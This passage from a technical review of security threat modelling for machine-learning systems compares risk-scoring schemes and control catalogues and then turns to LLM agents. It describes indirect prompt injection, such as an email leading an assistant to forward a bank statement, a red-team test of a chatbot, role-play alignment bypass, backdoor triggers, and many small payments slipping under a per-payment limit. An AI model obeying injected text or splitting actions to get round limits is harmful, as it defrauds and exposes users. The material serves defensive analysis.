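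In one paper's test of a chatbot, prompt injection (text in a language model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions) scored 4 × 5 = 20, which is critical. Added defences reduced the likelihood from 4 to 2, which lowered the score to 10, or medium. A caption in the same paper puts the critical range above 20, which would make the first score only high.

Multiplying likelihood by impact gives rare catastrophes a low risk rating. An attack with likelihood 1 and impact 5 scores 5, the same as a trivial attack that anyone could carry out. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give poisoning a model's weights as an example of likelihood 1, so their formula never rates it above low risk, whatever the model controls. A team using this scheme should review every threat with an impact of 5 separately.

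Using two ratings instead of five gives raters less to disagree about, but each rating affects the score more. If a second rater had rated the chatbot's likelihood as 3, the score would have dropped from 20 to 15. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that raters may differ and plan a study with several assessors.

### Simulating losses

ThreatFinderAI, the diagram-based tool described earlier, can estimate financial losses. For each risk, von der Assen and colleagues ask experts for ranges for the number of events and the loss per event, and for their confidence in each range. The program then runs 100,000 simulations. It draws the number of events from a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate, and the loss from a log-normal distribution, which allows for a few very large losses.

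Suppose LIGHT expects 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years, and is 90% confident that an attack would cost between 10,000 and 100,000 euros. The average can be worked out without a simulation:

1. The median loss of a log-normal distribution is the geometric mean of the two limits, √(10,000 × 100,000), or about 31,600 euros.
2. The logarithm of the loss follows a normal distribution, in which 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. The standard deviation σ is therefore ln(100,000/10,000) / (2 × 1.645), or about 0.70.
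3. The mean loss is the median times e^(σ²/2), or about 40,000 euros. It is higher than the median because of the rare large losses.
4. At 0.2 attacks a year, the mean annual loss is about 8,000 euros.

The simulation also shows the spread around this average. In a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.2, the chance of no attack in a year is e^(−0.2), or 82%. The chance of exactly one is 16%, and the chance of two or more is just under 2%. LIGHT will therefore lose nothing in most years, but will occasionally lose tens of thousands of euros.

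This can make the loss figures in ThreatFinderAI misleading. The tool shows an optimistic, an "expected" and a pessimistic loss, which are the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the simulated losses. The "expected" loss is therefore the median, although in statistics an expected value is a mean. Here 82% of years have no loss, so all three figures would be zero, and a manager might conclude that the threat costs nothing. Over ten years the chance of no attack falls to 14%, so all three figures are above zero. Von der Assen and colleagues used a ten-year period for their law firm, but the tool should also show the mean.

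The result is also sensitive to the experts' guesses. If LIGHT raised the upper limit from 100,000 to 200,000 euros, the mean loss per attack would rise from about 40,000 to 68,000. Von der Assen and colleagues accept that they cannot prove such estimates correct, because there is little data on AI risks. The assumption that events are independent is also doubtful, since an attacker who succeeds once may well attack again.

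Even so, a figure in euros, unlike a DREAD score, can be compared with the price of a fix. The ranges also show how uncertain the experts are.

### Keeping the property in view

The schemes differ in what a team has to supply and in how much they preserve of the analysis that came before.

| Scheme | What the team supplies | Result | Is the property at stake still visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Five ratings for each threat | A mean from 1 to 10 | Only through the threat's name |
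| Bug bar | An agreed table, then facts about who is affected or how sensitive the data are | A severity level | Partly, because some categories correspond to a property |
| Failure-mode severity | One rating for each failure mode | A minimum for the threat's score | Yes, if the analyst has linked the failure to a property |
| Likelihood × impact | Two ratings for each threat | A score from 1 to 25 | No, although raters consider confidentiality, integrity and availability when judging impact |
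| Loss simulation | Two ranges and confidence levels for each kind of loss | A distribution of losses in money | Yes, until the losses are added up |

ThreatFinderAI best preserves the link between a threat and the property it violates. It uses that property to suggest business losses, such as penalties and reputational damage for a breach of confidentiality. LIGHT could do much the same with any of the schemes by recording the asset and the property beside each score. An engineer could then see what needs protecting more easily from "integrity of the training labels, 4.4" than from "Tampering, 4.4".

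No scheme can rank a threat that the profiles miss, such as the possible leak of plant locations.

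## Choosing controls and checking that they work

In the abstract of their 2021 paper on STRIDE-AI, Mauri and Damiani promise support for the "selection, test and verification of security controls", but in the conclusion they put selection out of scope. In 2022 they wrote that no method of identifying threats is effective without guidance on choosing controls, and by that standard STRIDE-AI is incomplete. They also wrote that no control framework designed for machine-learning models was available.

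An engineer at LIGHT finishes the analysis knowing that she must protect the integrity of labels that the loggers' signatures don't cover. She still has to find a measure that does this, decide whether it is worth the money and check that it works.

### Distributed ledgers

Mauri and Damiani make one suggestion of their own, which is to use distributed ledgers. They argue that ledgers can provide a complete control framework for machine learning, partly because ledgers would make interfering with a model's inferences less attractive to attackers.

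A distributed ledger is a list of records that several organisations each keep a copy of. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, which is a short code computed from the entry's data that changes if the data changes. To alter an old entry unnoticed, someone has to recompute every later entry too, in enough copies to outvote the rest. The table applies the idea to LIGHT and TOREADOR.

| Property | What a ledger could do | What it leaves open |
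|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Reveal any change to a label or prediction after it goes on the ledger | Labels that were false from the start |
| Non-repudiation | Preserve signed predictions, so that neither side can withdraw one later | Stolen signing keys |
| Authenticity | Store signatures and the hash of the approved model | Little is gained, since a signature works without a ledger |
| Authorization | Record who received permission to do what | The server that runs the model still has to enforce the permissions |
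| Availability | Keep the records readable if one copy fails | Late or useless predictions |
| Confidentiality | Nothing | More organisations hold a copy of whatever is on the ledger |

Of the six properties, a ledger therefore helps with two and makes one harder to keep, so "complete" is much too strong a description.

The usual solution to the confidentiality problem, putting only hashes on the ledger and keeping the data elsewhere, works badly for labels because a label has only two possible values. Anyone who knows a reading can hash it with "fault" attached and again with "no fault", and see which hash is on the ledger. To prevent this, LIGHT would have to add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and keep that number secret.

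It is also doubtful that LIGHT needs a ledger, because only two organisations exchange data. If each signs what it sends and keeps what it receives, either can later prove what the other sent. A ledger might be justified if a dozen energy companies that did not trust each other were training one model together.

### From threat to vulnerability to control

ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) links threats to controls in a more conventional way. It lists the vulnerabilities that make each threat possible, then gives at least one control for each vulnerability. Of its 37 controls, 11 are organisational, 10 are ordinary technical measures and 16 are specific to machine learning.

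For poisoning, ENISA names 11 vulnerabilities and 13 controls. Six of the pairs are:

| Vulnerability | Control |
|---|---|
| Poor management of access rights | Give each role only the access it needs |
| Use of uncontrolled data | Check the source, format and content of all data |
| No detection of poisoned samples | Remove suspicious samples from the training set |
| No check of the model for poisoning | Test the finished model before release and regularly afterwards |
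| Too little data to withstand poisoning | Enlarge the training set |
| No indicators of normal functioning | Define such indicators and monitor them |

An appendix suggests ways to carry out each control. To remove suspicious samples, for example, engineers can use RONI (reject on negative impact), which discards samples that make the model worse. To test a finished model, they can use STRIP, which disturbs the model's inputs and measures how much its predictions vary. If an attacker has trained the model to respond to a hidden trigger, its predictions will stay unusually constant when the trigger is present. ENISA warns that STRIP can be very slow.

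An engineer can't tell from the tables or the appendix which of the 13 controls suits her case. STRIP looks for triggers, so it would probably miss an attacker at LIGHT who only flips fault labels. Enlarging the training set dilutes the poisoned data, but ENISA notes that this helps more against attacks that lower a model's general performance than against those that plant a backdoor.

ENISA treats label modification as a form of poisoning and gives it its own row. The row lists one vulnerability, an unreliable source of labels, and one control, using reliable sources. The appendix's only advice on that control is to manage connections with external systems. LIGHT labels its own data, so an engineer would find nothing useful in this row. The row on access rights is more useful, because there the appendix recommends separation of duties, meaning no single person can carry out a sensitive task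 alone.

The tables also contain mistakes. In one row, ENISA addresses model outputs that reveal too much about the model by reducing the information in them, which makes sense. In another row, it addresses the same vulnerability with security awareness training for staff, which will not change the outputs. Anyone who uses the tables has to check whether each control removes the vulnerability beside it.

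Kawamoto and colleagues sort controls by the asset that has the weakness, which fits an asset-based method better. They follow the data from one asset to the next and look for weaknesses in each. For data poisoning, they find three weaknesses in the data sources, four in the data sets, one in the learning method and one in the trained model. Many of the controls merely restate the weakness as something to fix. For example, the control for lacking a process to detect poisoning is to use techniques that detect it. Still, LIGHT can use the list to find several points where it can stop a flipped label, and Kawamoto and colleagues argue that one control is rarely enough.

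They also mark the controls that researchers had not studied enough. For attacks on a deployed model, the numbers differ sharply.

| Attack | Specific controls listed | Marked as under-studied |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of training data | 6 | 1 |
| Copying a model through queries | 6 | 3 |
| Inputs designed to exhaust computing resources | 6 | 6 |

The survey dates from January 2023, so researchers may have closed some of the gaps. A blank mark doesn't mean that a control works. Researchers have studied defences against evasion heavily, but Kawamoto and colleagues know of no algorithm that produces a model that answers every adversarial input correctly. A team can use the marks to see where it will have to rely on general measures. The practical advice for resource exhaustion is to monitor computing time and energy and to stop any computation that exceeds a limit.

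### Weighting controls by property

Neither list shows how much a control contributes to a particular property. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) defines 31 "evaluation factors", most of which are controls, and gives each a weight from 0 to 5 for its contribution to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each factor has separate weights for preventing incidents and for responding to them. A team using the framework then rates from 0 to 5 how relevant each control is to each asset.

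In their worked example, two controls help protect the integrity of an asset. The first has weight 3 and relevance 2, and the second has weight 4 and relevance 5. Multiplying weight by relevance gives 6 and 20, so the first control accounts for 6/26 of the asset's protection, or 23%, and the second for 77%. If the company has fully implemented the first and half implemented the second, the asset scores 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.5, or about 0.62 out of 1.

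This comes closer than anything else in this group to providing what STRIDE-AI lacks, but the arithmetic has a serious flaw. The shares for an asset always add up to 100%, so the score measures how much of its own list of controls a company has implemented, not whether the list is any good. Another asset in the same example has only one relevant control, with a weight of 1 out of 5 for preventing a loss of availability. That control still receives a share of 100%, so a company that implements it fully gets a perfect score for a weak defence. The printed share is also 100% for responding to a loss of availability, where the control's weight is 0.

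Breier and colleagues intend the weights to be the same for every company, but they publish them only for three hypothetical controls. A company that wants to use all 31 factors has to invent its own weights, and experts who disagree about an asset's security needs are unlikely to agree on weights either.

The framework also includes a cost formula. If s is how fully a company has implemented a control, from 0 to 1, the cost as a share of the maximum is

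((2s − 1)³ + 1) / 2

Raising a control's implementation level from 0 to 0.2 takes 39% of the cost of implementing it fully, going from 0.2 to 0.8 takes only another 22%, and going from 0.8 to 1 takes the remaining 39%. In the example, implementing the three controls to levels of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 gives the best value, at about 55% of the cost of full implementation.

Breier and colleagues assume the shape of this curve and give no data for it. It seems reasonable for staff training, where training most of the employees gives most of the benefit, but it would be a bad guide for some technical controls. If TOREADOR checked signatures on only 80% of the records, an attacker who found out which records it skipped would put all his false labels in those.

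### Newer catalogues

Since 2022, several standards bodies have started work on controls for AI. In the United States, NIST is adapting SP 800-53, the government's general catalogue of security controls. It plans a series of overlays, each selecting and adjusting controls for one kind of system. *NIST's New AI Security Controls* (Waters, 2025) lists the five subjects as generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and secure software development for AI.

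Progress has been slow. NIST hoped to publish the first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it had an annotated outline of the overlay for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive models, and NIST (2026) asked readers which further controls to include. The next entry on the project's page, dated 20 October 2026, reports only a new title, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, adopted because a presidential order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The predictive overlay is the one that would suit LIGHT, which could use whichever parts it wanted.

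For developers, NIST (2025) proposes mapping the controls in SP 800-53 to the practices in two other documents, one on secure development and one on the misuse of powerful models, if resources allow. Companies that already follow SP 800-53 would then not have to start again.

ISO/IEC 27090 will be an international standard with guidance on security threats to AI systems. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz cite it as a final draft still under development, but the tool accompanying their 2026 framework already produces reports meant to align with it. OWASP's AI Exchange is further along and free online. It links controls to individual threats, which it groups by whether they arise through use of a model, during development, or from ordinary attacks on the running system. ETSI's baseline requirements for AI security, first published in 2025, consist of 13 principles covering a system's life from design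 to disposal. A company can use them to find what it has neglected, but they are too general to determine how LIGHT should protect its labels.

Mauri and Damiani overstated the problem in 2022 when they complained that no control framework existed. Breier and colleagues had already published one, though it is weak, and Mauri and Damiani's own paper cites ENISA's list. An engineer can now look up controls for almost any well-known attack, but she still can't look up "integrity of labels that our own staff add" and find suitable measures with evidence of how well each one works. ENISA says that the controls specific to machine learning have not been thoroughly validated, and calls for standard benchmarks to compare them. Until such benchmarks exist, a longer catalogue mostly gives teams more options that they have to test themselves.

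### Protecting the solar plant's labels

The flipped labels at LIGHT are a good case for selecting controls by hand. As in the earlier example, an attacker wants to flip 100 of the 200 "fault" labels among 10,000 training records.

**Signing at the point of labelling.** The obvious fix is for LIGHT to sign each label when an employee or a program assigns it. The signature has to cover both the label and the reading, because otherwise an attacker could take a validly signed "no fault" label from one record and attach it to another. LIGHT should also sign a list of all the records in the batch, so that TOREADOR can detect missing or duplicate records. It should sign only after the anonymity agent has finished with the records.

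This stops anyone who alters labels in storage or on the way to TOREADOR, as well as an intruder who has stolen a LIGHT password but not the signing key. It does not stop an employee who assigns a false label and signs it, though the signature will show whose key he used.

**Separation of duties.** LIGHT could require a second employee to approve the labels. But if she reviews only the records marked "fault", because there are few of them, she will never see the 100 that the attacker changed. If she has to review all 10,000, she will probably start approving them without looking.

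**Checking the labels.** LIGHT has a better option, because its labels can be derived from its repair log, which records when equipment failed. A program can find every reading from the week before each failure and check its label. This check would catch all 100 changes if the log is complete and the attacker can't edit it.

A company without such a log has to check a random sample by hand. If 100 of 10,000 labels are false, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. If only 10 are false, the chance falls to about 26%, and the company would have to check about 2,600 records for a 95% chance. A reviewer who finds a single false label may also take it for an honest mistake.

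The table shows what each measure does in different circumstances.

| What goes wrong | Signed labels | Second approver | Check against the repair log |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes labels on the way to TOREADOR | Detected | Missed | Missed, if LIGHT runs the check before sending |
| A bribed employee assigns false labels | Missed, but traceable | Detected, if the approver looks properly | Detected |
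| The employee and the approver work together | Missed, but traceable | Missed | Detected |
| Someone falsifies the repair log as well | Missed | Probably missed | Missed |
| Nobody recorded the failure | Missed | Probably missed | Missed |

LIGHT should start with signing and checking, because they complement each other well. Separation of duties is most valuable between labelling and the repair log, so LIGHT should make sure that nobody who assigns labels can edit the log. This takes little effort and protects the check that everything else relies on. LIGHT could go further and replace hand labelling with a program that computes the labels from signed repair reports. That would be a redesign, which Shostack ranks above adding a control.

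Two popular defences would probably work poorly at LIGHT. Kawamoto and colleagues report that removing outliers works well against a small number of poisoned samples, because poisoned samples tend to look unusual. But half of the readings that precede a fault at LIGHT would be labelled "fault" and half "no fault", so neither group would stand out. Kawamoto and colleagues also recommend training several models on random parts of the data and combining their predictions. But each part would contain about the same mixture of true and false fault labels, so the models would tend to make the same mistake.

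Whatever controls LIGHT chooses, an insider with access to both the labels and the log could still deceive it, as could someone who steals the signing key or tampers with a sensor. LIGHT's managers would have to accept these risks explicitly or pay for more protection.

### Conflicts between properties

A control that protects one property can damage another. Logging every input and output is the simplest way to prove what TOREADOR predicted and from which readings. But the readings can reveal a plant's location, so a log kept for non-repudiation creates a new risk to confidentiality. The problem is worse for the mail provider, because a full log of its spam filter's inputs would be a second copy of every user's email.

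TOREADOR could log a signed hash of each reading combined with a random number, while LIGHT keeps the reading and the number. In a dispute, LIGHT would produce both and anyone could recompute the hash. The readings would then stay with LIGHT, which already has them. However, LIGHT would lose its proof if it lost the readings, so it needs good backups.

Other conflicts come from the defences themselves:

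- **Robustness and confidentiality.** Kawamoto and colleagues warn that some techniques for making a model resist evasion may also make it leak more about its training data. A likely reason is that these techniques make the model fit the surroundings of each training example very closely, so that it behaves differently on examples it has seen.
- **Privacy and accuracy.** ENISA notes that differential privacy can greatly reduce a model's performance. Faults are rare at LIGHT, and a method that limits the influence of each record may hide the few records that matter most.
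- **Explanation and evasion.** A model whose decisions are easy to understand can also be easier to fool, according to ENISA, because an attacker can see what to change.
- **Secrecy and accountability.** Attackers benefit from knowing how a system works, but so do auditors and customers. Kawamoto and colleagues leave developers to weigh the two.
- **Backdoor removal and accuracy.** Developers can remove a backdoor from a neural network by cutting out some of its parts. Kawamoto and colleagues point out that the model may then perform worse unless they train it again on enough data.

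When a control would hide information that some users need, a team can sometimes apply it only to other users. ENISA suggests hiding a model's confidence in its answers, since attackers can exploit the figures. But LIGHT's engineers need them, because a 90% chance of a fault calls for a quicker visit than a 55% chance. ENISA allows the amount of information to depend on who is asking, so LIGHT could show percentages to its engineers and only "fault" or "no fault" to anyone else. However, ENISA adds that attackers often need very little information and can sometimes make up for missing figures by sending more queries.

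Most of these warnings include no figure that a company could apply to its own system, and ENISA asks for more research on the trade-offs, so LIGHT would have to measure them itself. It could train its model with and without a proposed defence, then compare the faults missed, the training records leaked and the time taken. It should also test defences together, because two that work separately may interfere with each other.

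### Four checks and three tests

A control can exist, run without errors and still protect the wrong thing. Breier and colleagues cite a checklist by Barnard and Von Solms that separates these possibilities. Applied to signatures at LIGHT, it gives four questions:

1. Is the control there and switched on? TOREADOR has to check the signatures as well as receive them.
2. Does it work correctly? If a tester changes one digit in a signed record, TOREADOR should reject it.
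3. Does it achieve the goal in the security policy? The loggers' signatures could pass the first two checks and fail this one, because they cover the readings but not the labels.
4. Do people follow the procedure? Employees might share a signing key, or switch off the check when a batch is late.

The property profile helps most with the third question because it defines the goal. A test should therefore be an attempt to break the property itself. The three tests below cover integrity, confidentiality and availability.

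**Integrity of LIGHT's labels.** In a copy of the system, a tester changes the labels of 50 records, editing some in storage, swapping signatures between others and using a labeller's own account for the rest. LIGHT then counts how many reach the training set. It also sends an untouched batch through, since a check that rejected everything would catch all 50. Catching all 50 would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a check that missed 5.8% of such changes would still have a 5% chance of doing so. The result also applies only to changes like the ones the tester tried.

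**Confidentiality of the mail provider's training messages.** The provider's profile requires ε ≤ 1 for all of one user's messages together. To test this, an engineer takes 1,000 test accounts and tosses a coin for each to decide whether its messages go into the training set. A tester who knows the messages but not the coin tosses queries the finished filter and guesses which accounts are in. Random guessing would get about 500 right, so a score of 600 would show a leak. At ε = 1, no tester can expect to be right more than 73.1% of the time, so a score of 800 would show that ε is above 1. A score of 510 would show only that this tester did not find a leak, and a more skilled tester might. Kawamoto and colleagues name ML Privacy Meter and ML-Doctor as tools for measuring such leaks.

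**Availability of LIGHT's predictions.** LIGHT sets an alarm to sound if a prediction hasn't arrived within, say, 90 minutes of its readings. A tester then runs the model on the slower processor in a copy of the system. In the earlier example, readings arrive hourly and each set takes 80 minutes to process. The first prediction arrives in time, but the second set of readings has to wait 20 minutes for the first to finish, so its prediction would take 100 minutes. The alarm should therefore sound two and a half hours after the first readings arrive. If it doesn't, LIGHT is probably measuring whether the server is running instead of how old the predictions are.

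The same test shows why a team can't copy a control from a catalogue without checking that it fits the threat. A time limit on computations is sensible if one malicious input is clogging the system. But if an attack has slowed the whole model so much that every prediction takes more than 60 minutes, a 60-minute limit would stop them all and make the system unavailable, as the attacker intended.

### A before-and-after test of a chatbot

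Unlike Mauri and Damiani, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested controls. They built a chatbot on Llama-3-8b, a small language model, in a sandbox with no real users. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each one three times because a language model can answer the same prompt differently. Two reviewers independently judged whether each of the 150 attempts had succeeded and settled disagreements by discussion.

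After two defences were added, the share of successful attacks fell from 80% to 15%. One defence removed formatting code from the documents that the chatbot retrieved. The other marked off the retrieved text so that the model would treat it as material to read, not as instructions. The share fell in every category, from 70–90% to 10–20%.

The percentages can't all be exact. Each category had 30 attempts, so a rate of 85% would mean 25.5 successes and a rate of 15% would mean 4.5. The overall rate of 15% would likewise mean 22.5 successes out of 150. At best, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rounded their results. If they rounded each category to the nearest five percentage points, there must have been between 119 and 121 successes before the change and either 22 or 23 after it. The improvement is so large that this rounding would not affect the conclusion.

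Other limits matter more. Three runs of one prompt are likely to turn out alike, so the test is closer to 50 independent attempts than to 150. On that basis, the true rate after the change could plausibly be from about 8% to 27% for prompts of this sort. Because they added both defences at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed. They also don't report a second round of attacks by someone who knew about the defences. ENISA warns that attackers who adapt may bypass controls that stopped earlier attempts.

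A success rate of 15% is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If he sends ten different prompts, each with an independent 15% chance of success, he has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once, the same as with a single prompt before the defences went in. To keep the improvement, the company would also have to limit repeated attempts, or detect and respond to them.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz report no test of how the defences affect ordinary use. The defences alter every document the chatbot retrieves, so they might have made it worse at answering genuine customers. The rate of successful attacks would not show this, because a chatbot that refused to answer anybody would reduce that rate to zero.

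## Language models, agents and models supplied by others

STRIDE-AI suits a company that collects its own data and trains its own model. Suppose the mail provider now adds an assistant that handles requests such as "summarise this week's mail" or "pay the plumber's invoice". The assistant runs on a language model that another company trained and hosts. The provider never sees the training data, the validation data or the model's parameters, so it has no access to most of the assets in Mauri and Damiani's tables. Its engineers control only the text that goes into the model and what their software does with the output.

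The assistant is also an agent, meaning that the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, in this case programs that search the mailbox, send messages and make payments. A mistake by the spam filter puts a message in the wrong folder, but a mistake by the assistant can send money to a stranger. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, point out that many failures of a standalone language model end with its output, unless a person or another program acts on it. An agent can act on a bad decision, store it in memory and reuse it later.

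### The assistant's assets

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count prompts, tool descriptions and tool results among the inputs that need protection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) links confidentiality to the system instructions, integrity to memory and tools, and availability to defences against endless loops. The table gives each of the assistant's assets a profile drawn from the six properties.

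| Asset | Properties it needs | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompts | Authenticity, integrity, confidentiality, authorization, non-repudiation | Somebody at an unlocked laptop orders a payment |
| System instructions (the provider's standing orders to the model) | Integrity, confidentiality | An intruder deletes the line that requires confirmation of payments |
| Retrieved documents, including incoming mail | Authenticity, integrity, confidentiality, availability | A forged invoice seems to come from the plumber |
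| Memory (notes kept between tasks) | Authenticity, integrity, confidentiality, availability | A false note about the plumber's bank account redirects every later payment |
| Tool descriptions and results | Authenticity, integrity, availability | A doctored description tells the model to copy all mail to an outside address |
| Tool permissions | Integrity, authorization | The assistant gains the power to close the user's account |
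| Credentials | Confidentiality, availability, authorization | A thief copies the assistant's access token and uses it on his own computer |
| Actions | Integrity, availability, authorization, non-repudiation | The assistant makes a payment and nobody can establish who ordered it |

The integrity of an incoming email means only that nobody has changed it since it arrived. A malicious email can have integrity in this sense, so an analyst who checks only for changes will miss it.

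Memory needs authenticity because the provider has to know where each note came from. Baek and colleagues warn that a poisoned note can affect tasks long after the attacker's last contact. If several agents share a memory, the note can also reach agents that the attacker never interacted with. The provider should therefore keep each user's memory separate and record the source of every note.

Keeping the system instructions confidential matters less than it may seem. Leaked instructions can help an attacker plan, as Baek and colleagues note, but a payment limit should work even when the attacker knows about it. The provider should enforce the limit in the payment software and keep passwords out of the instructions.

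### Prompt injection as a test of authorization

Suppose a stranger sends the user an email that tells the assistant to forward her latest bank statement to him. When she asks for a summary of the week's mail, the assistant reads the stranger's email along with the rest and forwards the statement.

STRIDE-AI defines authorization as a restriction on who may present inputs to the model and receive its outputs. This definition doesn't distinguish the malicious email from an ordinary one. If the mail system counts as the presenter, neither email is a breach, because the provider authorised the mail system to present emails. If the sender counts as the presenter, the stranger's email is a breach, but so is any email from a new customer, and the assistant can't do its job if those are blocked.

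The part of the definition about outputs rules out this attack, because the stranger received a statement he had no right to see. But if he had told the assistant to delete the user's mail instead, he would have received nothing, and the definition would not have ruled out the attack.

Integrity comes closer, since it forbids unauthorised third parties from adding to the information a model uses. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use "contribute" for an attacker's ability to add to an asset without being able to read it, which they consider especially common and damaging in AI. The stranger can add text to the model's input without knowing what the user asked for. However, a friend's email adds text in the same way, so knowing who can contribute identifies who could carry out an injection but does not distinguish an attack from normal mail.

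Security engineers have long called this kind of problem the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes an agent that is authorized but used in an unintended way.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization. They propose tracking who gave authority to whom and where each piece of text came from. In the example, the forwarding looks legitimate because the user gave the assistant authority to send mail, but the origin of the text shows that the instruction came from a stranger. The provider has to combine the two kinds of information to detect the attack. Surapani and colleagues want it to do this at every tool use, because a check at login comes too early.

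Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, set out four conditions for a secure action:

- **Task alignment:** the agent is pursuing an objective that the user authorised.
- **Action alignment:** the action serves that objective.
- **Source authorization:** the instructions came from an authenticated source.
- **Data isolation:** information goes only where permissions allow.

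Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection, where the instructions are hidden in material the agent reads, as a breach of both source authorization and action alignment. For example, an agent asked to summarise a user's mail might follow a hidden instruction to forward a bank statement. This breaches source authorization because the instruction came from a stranger, and action alignment because forwarding the statement does nothing to summarise the mail. They class direct injection, where an authorised user's prompt conflicts with higher-ranking instructions such as the provider's, as a breach of task alignment.

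Source authorization is too strict on its own. A user might reasonably say "do what my accountant's email asks", even though the accountant has no account with the provider. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that finds a recipe and orders the ingredients. They class recipe blogs as unauthenticated, but an assistant that used one would have to buy the ingredients it lists. So users must be able to give a document some authority for a particular task.

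A repaired definition of authorization might read as follows:

*The agent acts only on the authority of an identified party who is entitled to give it, and only for the task that party set. Other people's text may inform an action but may not order one, unless the user has allowed this for the task. Information goes only to those permitted to receive it. These limits apply to a series of actions as well as to each action.*

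The last sentence is necessary because, as Baek and colleagues point out, a series of permitted steps can add up to a result that is not permitted. If the assistant may make payments of up to €100 without confirmation, an injected email could lead it to make 30 payments of €90, a total of €2,700, and each would pass the check. According to Surapani and colleagues, the two main unsolved problems in the field are limiting such accumulation and enforcing the rules while the agent runs.

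Even the repaired definition doesn't cover a forged invoice with the attacker's account number on it, because the user ordered the payment and the invoice contains false information but no instruction. That threat should be classed under the document's authenticity.

The definition is also hard to enforce. To apply it exactly, a program would have to identify which text caused the model to act, and Siu and colleagues accept that such perfect checks may not exist. Ordinary access control doesn't solve this problem. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) notes that access control reveals little about a request's purpose, the history behind it or where the information will go next.

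As a rough substitute, the provider could use software outside the model to require the user's confirmation before anything goes to a new address, if the assistant has read a stranger's email during the task. This would stop the theft of the bank statement, and nobody would have to work out which text the model followed. It would also interrupt some legitimate tasks, and the provider would need a separate rule for deletions.

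### The 2026 framework's six threats

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz adapt STRIDE to generative AI by renaming each threat. The last column gives a judgement on whether each new name still identifies the loss of a security property.

| STRIDE threat | New name | Their example | Does it still name a lost property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A service offering "free GPT-4" records its users' private code | Yes, authenticity |
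| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | Hidden triggers in training data cause wrong classifications | Partly, since poisoning is one way to lose integrity |
| Repudiation | Provenance loss | Somebody disables the logs, so nobody can trace a harmful output | Yes, but the property is traceability |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries reconstruct patients' data from a medical model | No, it names an attack |
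| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Special inputs maximise energy use and delay | Partly, since exhaustion is one way to lose availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | Role-playing prompts get a model to ignore its safety training | No, it names an attack |

Listing threats is reasonable, since STRIDE's original names are threats too, but the new names are narrower. "Tampering" covers every improper change, whereas "poisoning" suggests only changes to training data or the model. A company that rents its model can do little about those changes, but it can protect its system instructions and the assistant's memory. An analyst using the new names might overlook both. Similarly, "model inversion" doesn't cover forwarding a bank statement to a stranger.

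Provenance loss is a useful addition, but it doesn't replace repudiation. A provider could keep complete logs and later alter them, so a user who wants proof of what the assistant did also needs signatures.

The change to elevation of privilege is the most misleading. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a user who bypasses that training may obtain forbidden text without gaining any new permission. An attacker can also misuse an assistant's permissions through instructions injected into an email. This need not involve bypassing safety training, because forwarding a document is a normal task for the assistant.

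Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's own test shows why the distinction matters. They classed indirect prompt injection as alignment bypass. In one attack, a hostile email led their chatbot to reply that it had made an angry customer an administrator, and to print what looked like the user database. If the chatbot did change the customer's rights, that was ordinary elevation of privilege. But their description of the chatbot mentions no tool for changing accounts, so the model may have made up the whole reply. Before choosing a control, an engineer would need to know whether the reply was made up or the customer's rights had changed.

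*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original six threats and adds a seventh, "AI Agent-Specific Attacks", for prompt injection, unsafe tool use and subverted reasoning. No security property corresponds to this category, so an analyst can fill it only with attacks they already know about.

*MCPThreatHive* (2026) criticises STRIDE for not naturally capturing attacks on a model's reasoning, but keeps its six categories for sorting threats. All 38 threats in a catalogue for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, fit into these categories. This shows that the categories are broad enough to classify the threats, but not that an analyst who started from them would have found them all.

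### What only the supplier can see

In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that an organisation may have no control over much of the attack surface of a system it uses, including training data and ready-made models from other companies. But their failure analysis relies on the assets' owners, and nobody at the mail provider owns the language model's training set.

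ThreatFinderAI requires users to draw a supplier's data collection, which keeps poisoning on the list of threats, but the diagram doesn't show what the supplier actually did. Von der Assen and colleagues applied the tool to the law firm's letter-writing system, which was to use a rented language model. The firm's main concern was the confidentiality of customer data. The architect removed all threats from the model's development stages, reasoning that nobody would use customer data to train or refine the model. That is reasonable only if the supplier doesn't train on its customers' prompts. The firm can ask for this in the contract but can't confirm it from a diagram.

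Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest writing such assumptions down. For each component from outside, the analyst records what an attacker could have done to it before delivery and justifies the answer. The justification might be a record of the component's origin, the supplier's reputation or the amount of study that other people have given it. The mail provider might write:

| Supplier's asset | Assumption | Justification |
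|---|---|---|
| Training data | Outsiders could add text but could not alter the rest | The supplier collects text from the public web |
| Model parameters | No outsider changed them after training | An independent audit of the supplier's release process |
| Users' prompts | Some of the supplier's staff can read them, but the supplier does not train on them | The contract |

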